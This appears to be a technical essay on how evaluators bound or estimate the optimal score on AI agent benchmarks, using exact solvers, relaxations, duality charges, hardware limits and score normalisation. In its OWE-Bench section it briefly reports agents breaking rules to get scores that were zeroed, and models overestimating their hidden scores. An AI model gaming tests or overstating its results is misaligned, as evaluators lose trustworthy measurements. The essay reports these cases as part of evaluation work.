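Without a third test, a second adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first or contradicts it and leaves the agent guessing. An agent that looks just one test ahead therefore stops after the first and earns 0.75, 0.03 below its ceiling. An agent that always runs three tests and follows the majority is right 89.6% of the time, exactly as often as the best policy, but earns only 0.746. Compared with someone who can see the prize, either agent would seem to have lost about a quarter of the achievable score, but 0.22 of that loss comes from the rules.

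The two-door task is a milder variant of the tiger problem, a standard test for planning under uncertainty. In the version that *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, opening the empty door earns a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, and listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives a false signal 15% of the time. *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* (2025) solved a version with the same error rate numerically and found that the agent should open a door once the signals favoring it outnumber those against it by three. In one of 100 simulations, that policy opened the tiger's door after three false signals in a row. The chance of error at a lead of three is about 0.5%, so one such error is no reason to doubt the solution.

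### Language models against exact optima

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, built a version of Twenty Questions with a computable optimum. A table lists the attributes of 25 or 100 animals, cars or places. The model must identify a hidden item by asking about one attribute at a time, and every answer is truthful. Larger tables contain 100, 200 or 300 abstract objects with attributes such as colour and shape. The belief is just the set $C$ of items that fit the answers so far, and the lowest expected number of further questions is

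$$\text{Cost}(C) = \min_{q} \Big( 1 + \sum_{v} \frac{|C_v|}{|C|}\, \text{Cost}(C_v) \Big)$$

where $C_v$ is the set that remains if question $q$ gets answer $v$. For example, questions that split four items evenly identify the target in 2 questions. If each question can only single out one item, the average rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25.

Dutta and colleagues prove by induction that this recursion gives the true optimum. Any strategy starts with a question and continues within the set that the answer leaves, so if the formula is right for all smaller sets, it is right for the current one. The optimum depends on the table, but it is at least 4.72 yes/no questions on average for 25 distinguishable items and at least 6.72 for 100, however good the questions are.

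Dutta and colleagues tested seven models without tools, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They plot each model's remaining uncertainty after every question against the optimum. The models made steady progress in both the yes/no and the larger tables but asked more questions than necessary.

It is less clear how much of that excess comes from poor planning. The optimal strategy uses the entire table, whereas the prompt templates in the paper list only the attribute names. Models can partly make up for this with general knowledge when the objects are animals or cars, but not when they are abstract. The paper notes that a planning test on invented objects typically requires putting the table in the prompt. If the models saw only the names, some of their excess on the abstract tables is restriction cost.

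*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a problem closer to the two doors. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the probabilities vary by instance. An agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, or commit to a box and finish. Over 100 instances, the reference policy earned an average reward of 0.649. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.625 when it could reason and was given the probabilities, and its moves matched the reference policy's in 94% of instances. Without the probabilities, it averaged 0.476 and matched in 23%.

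The reference policy commits if some box's probability exceeds γ and otherwise checks the most likely box. Ding and colleagues refer to a proof that this is optimal, but the rule as they state it fails on a small case. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and γ = 0.5. Under the rule, the agent checks, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. It finds the prize 40% of the time, for a reward of 0.5. Otherwise two equally likely boxes remain, and the agent can expect 0.25 whether it guesses or checks again. Checking is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35, while committing at once is worth 0.40. The rule would be right for two boxes, because one check always reveals where the prize is. With three, it can make the agent check when committing is worth more, so if the 0.649 came from this rule, it is an attained reference and the ceiling may be higher.

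The result without probabilities also looks different against its own ceiling. An agent that doesn't know them has to treat the boxes as equally likely, and backward induction then gives

$$C(\gamma) = \max\Big\{ \tfrac{1}{3},\;\; \tfrac{\gamma}{3} + \max\big(\tfrac{\gamma}{3}, \tfrac{2\gamma^2}{3}\big) \Big\}$$

This averages 0.50 over the eleven discount factors in the experiment (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1). The model's 0.476 is about 0.03 lower, roughly as close as it came to the reference when it had the probabilities. A sample of 100 instances is too small to conclude much from either gap. But the drop from 0.625 to 0.476 seems to come mostly from the missing information, and a low match rate is to be expected when the agent can't see the numbers the rule depends on.

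*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tests whether a model can identify one of $N$ documents with exactly $\log_2 N$ yes/no questions, which is ten questions for 1,024 documents. Only a strategy that halves the remaining documents with every question is sure to win, so the ceiling is 100% if such questions always exist and every answer is correct. Kimi K3 won 82% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol 72% and GLM-5.3 66%.

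How evenly the answers divide between yes and no is the paper's strongest predictor of this ordering, but it can't explain most of the losses. GLM-5.3's answers were 44% yes, which by the paper's formula leaves an average of 1.07 candidates after ten questions and should still allow a win rate above 90%. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had 49% yes answers but finished ten points apart. The overall split can be even when individual questions are lopsided, if some nearly always get a yes and others nearly always get a no.

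*AlgoWorlds* (2026) tests agents on 120 optimisation problems whose data they must collect through tools. Each problem has a single best solution, which the benchmark's creators verified independently. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the seven models tested, found that exact solution 38.61% of the time, though it produced solutions that obeyed the rules much more often. According to the paper, most models missed the optimum even when they had gathered enough information to identify it. The score treats a solution 1% worse than the best the same as a terrible one.

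The most recent models appear in *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which simulates a coding agent in a world with 46 reachable states and some hidden variables. The expected cost of any strategy can be calculated exactly.

| How the agent chooses its moves | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, quick judgement | 32.96 |
| Claude Opus 5, after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Dynamic-programming table over the visible state | 29.94 |
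| QMDP, a planner that tracks a belief | 27.9 |
| Planner that knows the hidden variables | 18.82 |

Claude's choices agreed with the table's in only 54% of states (quick) and 59% (reasoned), but took only 10% and 8% longer, so many of the disagreements must have added little time. An agent that can remember what it has seen can do better than the table, as QMDP does by tracking a belief. QMDP isn't optimal in general either, because it chooses as if the hidden variables will become visible after the next move, and so undervalues moves that gather information. The shortest achievable time for an agent with memory is therefore between 18.82 and 27.9 minutes. The table is still the closer comparison for Claude's scores, because Claude picked one move for each visible state.

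These comparisons are harder to interpret when the agent and the reference have different information. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated partner and compared them with a dynamic-programming policy that is optimal for that simulator, up to some rounding. To find where a model loses value, they also gave it the exact probabilities for the partner's hidden traits, and then the traits themselves. They attribute the gap that remains when the model knows the traits to "control", meaning poor use of correct information. This gap is negative if the fully informed model beats the rounded reference.

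In the two-door example, the control gap can be negative even without rounding. A perfect agent earns 0.78 whether it calculates its own beliefs or is given them, and 1.00 if it is told where the prize is. If the reference has to work from beliefs, it scores 0.78, so the perfect agent's control gap is 0.78 − 1.00 = −0.22. A small positive gap could therefore hide serious mistakes that the extra information has offset.

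### Why exact computation soon fails

The two-door table stays small because opposite results cancel. In most tasks, evidence doesn't cancel so neatly. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) counts the beliefs a learner can reach by asking up to $Q$ questions with $A$ possible answers each. Every question is either unasked or has one of its answers, which gives up to $(1+A)^Q$ combinations. Four yes/no questions give 81, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Dutta and colleagues expect their own exact solver to fail on larger tables because of the same growth.

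A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to help in general. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares tasks in which the agent sees the whole state with tasks in which it sees only part. Fully observed tasks can be solved in polynomial time, so doubling the size of the task multiplies the work by no more than a fixed factor. Size here means the full list of states, so even these tasks can be out of reach. In chess, for example, players see the whole board, but no computer could store a table of all the positions.

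Solving partially observed tasks with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for all of these tasks would also solve the rest of PSPACE quickly, including notoriously hard scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has proved that such a method can't exist, but few computer scientists expect one. *Belief-State Engine* points out that with no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case.

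Considering only simple policies doesn't help enough. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that calculating the expected score of even one given small policy is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class that contains those scheduling and routing problems.

These are worst-case results, and a task's structure can make parts of it easy. In Deb and Krishnan's stock-ordering task, the six hidden conditions change independently of one another and of the agent's orders, so their reference program can keep a small, exact probability distribution for each condition instead of an enormous one covering all six. The costs don't separate this way, because a port delay holds up the goods needed to meet a rise in demand. The program therefore still relies on simulation to choose its orders.

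## What can stand in for an optimum that cannot be computed?

When nobody can compute a ceiling, evaluators can still look for an upper bound on it and, below it, a reference score that has actually been attained. If the two are close, the exact ceiling hardly matters.

### Bounds from easier tasks

The usual way to prove an upper bound is to remove a restriction and solve the resulting easier task, called a relaxation. The hint that gave the 80% bound for the ten boxes was one example. The evaluator has to find the relaxation's best score, or an upper bound on it, because a suboptimal solution to the easier task could score less than the best solution to the original.

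Removing the restriction on information often makes a task much easier to solve, because a solver who knows every hidden fact and future chance event only has to plan a fixed list of actions for each run. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes the method as a simulation that draws a complete future at random, then finds the best actions for someone who knows it. The average score over many futures estimates the upper bound. In Deb and Krishnan's stock-ordering task, an evaluator would draw 26 weeks of demand and port delays and find the cheapest orders for someone who knew them in advance. No agent could beat the resulting average cost in the long run.

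This bound can be far too high, because perfect information is very valuable in many problems, as Balseiro and Brown (2019) note in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*. In the dice game from the previous section, the prophet's 4.96 is close to the ceiling of 4.67. But in the ten-box task, an agent that can see the prize always finds it, so the bound is 100% and therefore useless.

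An evaluator can also relax a budget by replacing the limit with a penalty. Suppose the box-opening agent may open any number of boxes, but loses a fixed number of points for every opening beyond four and gains the same number for every opening it leaves unused. An agent that keeps to four openings is never penalized, so the best score under this scheme is an upper bound whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 18.2 percentage points gives the lowest bound, 72.7%, the same figure as when the limit of four applies only on average. This technique, called Lagrangian relaxation, is most useful when many small tasks are linked only by a shared budget, because replacing the budget with a penalty lets the evaluator solve each task separately.

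Linear programming gives a bound without a solution to any version of the task. It replaces the Bellman equation with inequalities. Take any numbers $W$ that are zero or more after the last step and satisfy

$$W_t(s) \ge r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{t+1}(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Working backward from the last step shows that $W$ is at or above the true value everywhere, so its value at the start is an upper bound. Linear programming is a standard way to find the smallest numbers that satisfy such inequalities. If there are too many states to give each its own number, the evaluator can choose a simple formula for $W$ and adjust only a few numbers in it.

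In the box task, the simplest formula assigns the same value, $c$, to every remaining opening. The fourth opening, with seven boxes left, succeeds one time in seven, so $c$ must be at least 1/7. Setting $c$ to 1/7 also satisfies the inequalities for the earlier openings. Four openings are therefore worth at most 4/7, or 57.1%.

### Charging for forbidden information

*Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) develops a general way to tighten the full-information bound. The solver still has full information, but its score is penalized for using information that isn't permitted. The penalty must not lower the average score of any policy that uses only permitted information, so the best such policy still averages at least the ceiling. The solver can follow that policy or use the extra information, so its best average score is still an upper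 bound on the ceiling.

Suppose the solver in the ten-box task knows where the prize is. Let $p$ be an honest agent's chance of finding the prize in the next box, which is 1/10 for the first box, 1/9 for the second and so on. The solver loses $1-p$ if the box holds the prize and gains $p$ if it is empty. An honest agent breaks even on average, because it loses $1-p$ with probability $p$ and gains $p$ with probability $1-p$.

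For the solver, finding the prize is now worth $1-(1-p) = p$, exactly as much as opening an empty box. Since finding the prize ends the game, its best plan is to avoid the prize until at least the fourth opening:

$$\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 47.9\%$$

The charge lowers the bound from 100% to 47.9%, which is still above the ceiling of 40%. A better charge would lower the bound to the ceiling itself. An honest agent's overall chance of success is 40% at the start and 33.3% after one empty box. Suppose the solver gains that 6.7-point difference if the first box is empty, loses 60 points if it holds the prize, and faces matching charges on later openings. The solver then ends up with exactly 40% whichever boxes it opens.

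Brown, Smith and Sun prove that a perfect charge of this kind exists in general. But calculating it requires the true values of all the states, which would already give the ceiling, so in practice evaluators use approximate values. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) describes how to assess a policy by building the charge from that policy's own estimated values. The policy then falls short of the ceiling by at most the difference between its score and the resulting bound.

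The approximate values can also come from another bound. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) proves that if these values satisfy inequalities like those above, the charged bound is at least as tight as the original bound. In the box task, the linear programming bound is 57.1%, and a charge built from it gives a bound of 48.6%.

| Source of the bound for the ten-box task | Bound |
|---|---|
| Solver sees the prize | 100% |
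| Solver knows which half of the row holds the prize | 80% |
| Price on openings instead of a limit | 72.7% |
| Linear programming with one adjustable number | 57.1% |
| Solver sees the prize, charge built from the 57.1% bound | 48.6% |
| Solver sees the prize, charge built from the chance of success at each opening | 47.9% |
| Ceiling | 40% |

Brown, Smith and Sun tested the method on valuing financial options and on managing inventory when demand follows an unknown and changing pattern, and got tight bounds with little extra computation in both cases. Their inventory problem resembles Deb and Krishnan's, so the method might work on theirs too. It would need many simulated futures, because the average of a small sample can fall below the ceiling by chance.

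### Limits set by hardware

Some upper bounds come from the machine on which a program runs. A graphics processor (GPU) performs many calculations at once, and programmers call a routine that runs on it a kernel. A kernel needs time for arithmetic and time for moving data to and from memory. These can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the minimum running time:

$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

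The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009, calculates an upper limit on a program's speed from the processor's peak rates of computation and data movement. Suppose a GPU can perform 1,000 trillion operations and move 3 trillion bytes per second, and a kernel has to multiply a table of 300 million numbers by a single column of numbers. Each number in the table takes up two bytes and requires one multiplication and one addition. The 600 million operations take only 0.0006 milliseconds, but reading the table's 600 million bytes takes at least 0.2 milliseconds, so no kernel that does this work can finish faster than that.

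If the agent starts with a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds, the largest possible speedup is tenfold. An agent that cuts the time to 0.25 milliseconds achieves an eightfold speedup, and better programming could save at most another 0.05 milliseconds. The limit changes with the task. Multiplying the same table by 1,000 columns at once takes at least 0.6 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is then the slower part.

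The roofline time is a proven lower limit only if every possible kernel has to do at least the amount of work assumed in the calculation. A different algorithm might need fewer operations, and some of the data might already be in the chip's fast internal memory. Real kernels also rarely run at the hardware's peak speed, so the best achievable time is usually somewhat longer than the roofline limit.

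### Enclosing the ceiling

An attained reference may come from the best known solution to a design problem, an expert hired to do the task, a program written for the purpose or another AI model. If the reference policy averages $L$, the upper bound is $U$ and the agent averages $V$, then

$$L \le C(R) \le U \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - V \;\le\; \text{shortfall} \;\le\; U - V$$

In the box task, the ceiling lies between the volunteers' 38% and the upper bound of 47.9%. An agent at 36% therefore falls short of it by 2 to 11.9 points (the true shortfall is 4). A developer can use the width of this range to decide whether to keep refining the estimate of the ceiling. If the range were 2 to 3 points, the developer could stop, but if it were 2 to 60, they would need a tighter bound or a better reference before judging the agent.

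The bound and the reference can come from different restrictions and remain valid, as long as the solver used for the bound had at least as much freedom as the agent and the policy used for the reference had no more than the agent.

### The 26 ceilings of OWE-Bench

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released by the company Mercor in November 2026, uses nearly all of these methods. It gives an agent 4 to 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up database software or designing an electric aircraft. The starting solution scores 0%, and a solution that reaches the "ceiling" scores 100%. The paper uses "ceiling" loosely, to mean an estimate of what current technology can attain.

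| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Solving every chess puzzle |
| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | Closing 95% of the gap to a hardware limit |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | A concrete building 0.37% cheaper than the best known design |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Satellite image repair by a program trained on the hidden answers |
| Target set by the authors | 2 | An aircraft that earns the maximum of 100 points |

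Only the exact answers are certain to be upper bounds, and they may be far above the true ceiling. In the chess task, agents retrain a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which then has to solve 1,000 hidden puzzles. Solving all 1,000 is a certain upper bound, but a model of that size may be unable to reach it after the 17.5 hours of work the task allows.

The engineering bounds combine physical limits with judgement. Cole and colleagues assume that kernels can reach 35% of the GPU's peak arithmetic speed on a quantum-chemistry task and 56% of roofline efficiency on a seismic-wave task. These figures may be closer to the true ceiling than the raw hardware limit is, but an unusually good kernel could beat them. For a third task, they take the limit from the fastest kernel that only reads the necessary data. This is a relaxation, since the task also requires calculation, but they measured the kernel's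 speed and didn't prove that no other kernel could read the data faster.

A best known result is a score that somebody has reached, but a ceiling set some margin beyond it is a guess. In the task of compressing a database's history into a short script, the ceiling is 94% of the shortest known script's length. The shortest possible script may be longer than that or much shorter.

Several of the models and reference solutions use information the agent doesn't have. The storm-surge reference, for example, uses the true hydrodynamics, which the agent has to infer from past records. Other estimates are uncertain. A cost model for the graphics library LVGL estimates that processor instructions can be reduced at most 6.64-fold, with a range of 3.7 to 8.3. If the true limit is 3.7, even perfect code would score far below 100%.

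Cole and colleagues warn that some of their ceilings may be unreachable and that agents may exceed others, so they treat the scores as only a rough comparison of the room left for improvement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of 14 models, averaging 54.6% over eight attempts per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2%. The 45.4-point gap between Fable 5.2's score and 100% includes both the model's own shortfall and the errors in 26 estimated ceilings.

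Fable 5.2's best attempts help to separate the two. Counting only the best of its eight attempts on each task raises its average to 68.3%. A lucky run in the box task may not be repeatable, but anyone can submit a finished design or program again. So at least 14 of the missing points were achievable, apart from some luck in the grading.

The way the tasks were chosen probably increased the share of ceilings that are too high. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling, and a task is more likely to pass this check if its ceiling is an overestimate. This and other checks reduced about 400 candidates to 26.

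In the aircraft task, one of 112 attempts reached the ceiling. That design, by Fable 5.2, earned all 100 points the rules allow on the 34 hidden test flights, so the bound and the reference are equal. This establishes the highest possible score on those flights, but it doesn't show that the aircraft is the best possible. The 100-point scale was calibrated by hand against reference designs, and a better aircraft would earn no more.

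Even a score that an agent has reached can mislead if it comes from the wrong test cases. Agents in OWE-Bench can test their work on sample cases but are scored on hidden ones. On 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, finished work scored 18 points higher on the sample cases than on the hidden ones. When asked to predict their hidden scores, the models overestimated them by 21 points on average. OWE-Bench also set eight scores to zero because the agents had broken the rules to get them, and such scores can't serve as references either.

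#### More time, same ceiling

Cole and colleagues also ran six of the models with shorter time limits. Every model scored higher with more time, and the order of the models changed:

| Share of the full time limit | 1/128 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9% | 22.1% | 34.1% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1% | 27.6% | 32.3% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 31.6% | 41.6% |
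| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7% | 26.6% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 41.2% |

All these percentages use the same 26 ceilings, whatever the time limit. The shortest limit is about two to eight minutes, and training a model or testing a database takes time however skilled the agent is, so the true ceiling at that limit is surely lower on some tasks. Part of the drop from 54.6% to 2.9% therefore comes from the time limit reducing what any agent could achieve, but we can't measure how much with fixed ceilings.

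Another of their experiments comes closer to separating restriction cost from shortfall. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. Of its 48 eight-hour runs, 38 finished within four hours, so the shorter limit would have allowed them too. Most of the gain therefore looks like shortfall. The pattern was the same on a storm-surge task, where the gain was 7.1 points and 40 of 48 runs finished within four hours.

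### MASBench's reference planner

A reference program may be neither an upper bound nor an attained reference. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tests teams of four to eight language-model agents in a 50-round game where they collect wood, sand and stone on a grid and carry them to warehouses. Each agent sees only a small area around itself and can send at most one message per round, to a single teammate. The benchmark reports the team's total as a percentage of a reference planner's total on the same map.

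The planner is a conventional program that reads the entire map. For each possible delivery, it adds up the distance to the resource, the distance from there to a suitable warehouse, and one round each for picking up and putting down. It then assigns deliveries greedily, always taking the one that looks best at that moment and never reconsidering. It repeats this with several rules for what counts as best, such as the most units per round or the shortest distance, and keeps the highest total.

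The planner's total is higher because it sees the whole map, while the agents have only a limited view. Ignoring collisions also raises the total, since the planner can send two agents through the same narrow gap at once. Its greedy choices lower the total. Suppose an agent with ten rounds left can deliver two units in three rounds or four units in ten. A planner that picks the option with the most units per round chooses the two units and then has too little time for the four. Another of its rules might handle this case correctly, but none is guaranteed to find the best plan for a whole team.

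The planner's total isn't a proven upper bound, because better plans may exist. It isn't an attained reference either, because no team has carried out the plan under the agents' restrictions. Collisions might prevent even a team that could see the whole map from carrying it out. A team at 60% of the planner's total could therefore be closer to or further from its real ceiling than that figure suggests.

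Chu and colleagues call the planner's total a heuristic reference, not "a guaranteed global optimum or strict upper bound". They say it equals a map's theoretical maximum only when the planner fills the whole quota. One of their maps has a quota of 36 units of each resource, so no team can score more than 108. If the planner also reaches 108, then 100% on that map is an upper bound. Even then, a team might not be able to collect all 108 units, because the plan ignores collisions and relies on the full map.

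No team beat the planner in the experiments. This is only weak evidence that the planner's total is high enough to serve as a ceiling, because the best combination of model and team setup averaged 62%. Dividing by the quota on every map would give a looser scale, but one with a proven upper limit. A program that played from the agents' local views would provide a reference score that had actually been achieved.

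### People as the reference

For open-ended work, the best available reference often comes from people. METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) scored each of seven machine-learning research tasks on a scale where the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. About a quarter of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts matched or beat the reference solution, so a score of 1 was not a ceiling. The experts' results weren't a ceiling either, since in one task an AI agent wrote a faster GPU kernel than any of them did.

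A more recent benchmark counts how many actions people need. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents short games on a coloured grid, without instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. An action is a move that affects the game. An agent's reasoning steps and tool calls between moves don't count. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the official scoring rule for each completed level:

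$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ is the upper median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. The upper median is the middle value, or the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. An agent that matches $h$ earns 100% for the level, one that takes twice as many actions earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this scoring heavily penalizes unguided exploration.

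Unfinished levels earn nothing, and each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. An agent that completes only the first three levels of a six-level game can score at most 6/21, or 28.6%. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100%, so the extra 15% on a fast level only compensates for slow ones.

A score of 100% therefore means roughly that the agent was as efficient as the middle player among those who finished a level. It does not prove that the agent played perfectly. Most improvements beyond this point also don't raise the score, because an agent reaches the 1.15 limit with about 7% fewer actions than $h$ and earns nothing more by halving the number of actions.

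Using the fastest person instead of the middle one wouldn't fix this. If enough people try a game without instructions, someone will guess the goal immediately, and that record may be better than any policy's average. In the ten-box task, about one volunteer in ten finds the prize in the first box they open, but no policy can do so every time. In a game with less luck, the record may instead be worse than the ceiling, because a perfect player would explore more efficiently than anyone who tried.

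For ARC-AGI-3, a relaxation would give a firm limit in the other direction. A computer that knew the rules could search for the shortest winning sequence in each level, and no player could win in fewer actions. That limit would usually be too strict a standard for a newcomer, since even a perfect newcomer has to use some actions to find out what the controls do. The lowest number of actions that a newcomer could expect to need would lie between that limit and the average number taken by a player who started without instructions.

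## How should a result be expressed relative to its ceiling?

In the earlier example from Deb and Krishnan's stock-ordering task, Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, compared with $6,932 for the reference program and $9,101 for the simple rule. If the program's average stands in for the ceiling, the agent's result can be described in three ways: it spent $1,607 too much, the reference program spent 0.81 times as much as it did, or it covered 26% of the distance from the simple rule to the reference. All three are correct, but 0.81 makes the agent seem much closer to the ceiling than 26% does.

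With $r$ for the agent's result, $c$ for the ceiling and $b$ for the baseline, the three forms are

$$\text{shortfall} = c - r, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{r}{c}, \qquad \text{normalised score} = \frac{r-b}{c-b}$$

When lower is better, as with costs, the shortfall becomes $r-c$ and the ratio becomes $c/r$, but the formula for the normalised score stays the same. If nobody knows $c$, an evaluator can instead report where the result lies relative to an attained reference and a proven bound.

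### What each form assumes

The shortfall is in the same units as the score, which suits a company that wants to know how many dollars it is losing. It treats every dollar or point as equally valuable, so it misleads when tasks differ in size. A game that lasts three times as long usually offers more reward, and an agent that loses the same share of it will have a larger shortfall. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) therefore gives its gaps as percentages. A fine-tuned model's gap to the computed optimum was 3% on five-step tasks and 15% on ten- and fifteen-step tasks.

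The ratio has no units, but it needs a meaningful zero. If an agent's investments return 10% in a year when the best possible return was 20%, the ratio of the returns is 0.5. But if the account started with $100, it ends with $110 out of a possible $120, a ratio of 0.92. Unavoidable costs have a similar effect. If the importer also had to pay $10,000 in rent, Claude's ratio would rise from 0.81 to 0.91 although it ordered no better. Even the simple rule has a ratio of 0.76.

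The normalised score avoids this problem, because adding rent to every cost or converting dollars to euros leaves it at 0.26. But it requires two fixed points. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that random guessing can supply the lower one, but that the upper one can be harder to determine. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, gives the best model in each comparison a 1 and the worst a 0. Three models with raw scores of 80, 82 and 90 would get 0, 0.2 and 1. If a fourth model then scored 50, the normalised score of the model with 82 would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, even though its raw score stayed the same.

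The scores chosen as 0% and 100% can also change the conclusion. Researchers who test agents on Atari video games have long set random play at 0% and a particular human player at 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on this scale and found that their median was about 4,400%. A well-known agent with a median of 200% therefore looked superhuman but was far below the records.

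### When two agents change places

How a result is expressed relative to its ceiling matters most when an evaluator averages over tasks. Suppose task 1 has a ceiling of 40 and task 2 has a ceiling of 90.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (ceiling 40) | 36 | 20 | X |
| Task 2 (ceiling 90) | 45 | 72 | Y |
| Mean raw score | 40.5 | 46 | Y |
| Mean shortfall | 24.5 | 19 | Y |
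| Mean ratio | 0.70 | 0.65 | X |
| Mean normalised score (baselines 0 and 40) | 0.50 | 0.57 | Y |

The mean shortfall always ranks the agents in the same order as the mean raw score, because both agents face the same ceilings. The ratio divides by 40 on task 1 and by 90 on task 2, so a point on task 1 counts 2.25 times as much, and X leads. If a trivial program scores 40 on task 2, the normalised score divides by only 50 there, and Y leads again.

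All of these averages are valid. If the points are dollars, the raw mean is the right one. If each task tests a separate skill and the evaluator wants them to count equally, one of the other two makes more sense. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that a simple average implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more headroom. Averaging each agent's rank on each task avoids the question of scale but ignores how large the differences are, so X and Y would tie.

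Such reversals also occur in real benchmarks. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had agents tune the settings of 30 machine-learning experiments and compared their results with those the original researchers had reported. Phi-4-14B beat Kimi-2.6 on the mean normalised score, 0.130 to 0.110, but lost on the mean ratio, 66.9% to 70.4%. The reported results aren't ceilings for these agents, because each training run in the main experiment got only about a tenth of the original training budget.

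### Between a reference and a bound

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, set agents 107 planning problems from areas such as transport, manufacturing and healthcare. An agent has 45 minutes to write a program, which then has five minutes to produce a plan. Any plan that breaks a hard rule gets zero. The scorer compares every other plan with the cost $R$ of a verified reference solution and, where one exists, with a proven bound $B$ that no plan can beat. If $g$ is the plan's improvement on the reference and $W = |R-B|$ is the width between reference and bound, the quality score is

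$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(1 + \frac{g}{W},\, 0,\, 2\Big)$$

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 2 with 2. A plan that matches the reference gets 0.5, and one that reaches the bound gets 1. A plan must score above 0.4 to pass.

If the reference cost is 1,000 and the bound is 950, the width is 50. A plan costing 990 improves on the reference by 10 and scores ½ × (1 + 10/50) = 0.6. A plan costing 1,010 scores ½ × (1 − 10/50) = 0.4 and just fails. If the score were instead the reference cost divided by the plan's cost, the two plans would score 1.01 and 0.99.

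This is still a normalised score. Its ceiling is the bound of 950 and its baseline is 1,050, as far above the reference as the bound is below it. The baseline therefore depends on the bound the evaluator proved, and a weaker bound makes the test easier. If the evaluator had proved a bound of only 900, the width would be 100, and the plan costing 1,010 would score 0.45 and pass. The paper gives 0.05% as an example width. With a reference of 1,000, that is 0.5, and a plan would have to cost less than 1,000.10 to pass.

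If the reference and the bound are practically equal, the reference is practically optimal, and the scorer switches to a fallback rule. Matching the reference then earns 1.0 instead of 0.5. A plan that is worse than the reference by the task's tolerance gets 0.5, and one that is worse by 1.4 times the tolerance fails. This is sensible for each task alone, but equally good plans on different tasks can get different scores. If the reference of 1,000 is the true optimum but nobody can prove a bound above 950, a perfect plan gets 0.5.

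The best of 14 combinations of model and software, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 38 tasks, which is 35.51% of all tasks, and 20.59% of the hard ones. Its feasibility rates suggest that it followed the rules on about 61 tasks, so about 23 of its valid plans fell short on quality. Claude Opus 4.6 passed one task fewer, but that difference isn't meaningful because each ran the benchmark only once. Over three runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 47 tasks at least once but only 14 every time.

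*VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reached 42.99% with GPT-5.4 by adding separate checks of the plans. The number of valid plans rose from about 61 to 72, while their average quality rose only from 0.56 to 0.58, so most of the gain came from breaking fewer rules. The comparison is imperfect because Ma and colleagues didn't match the computing effort and used results on the same benchmark to develop their system.

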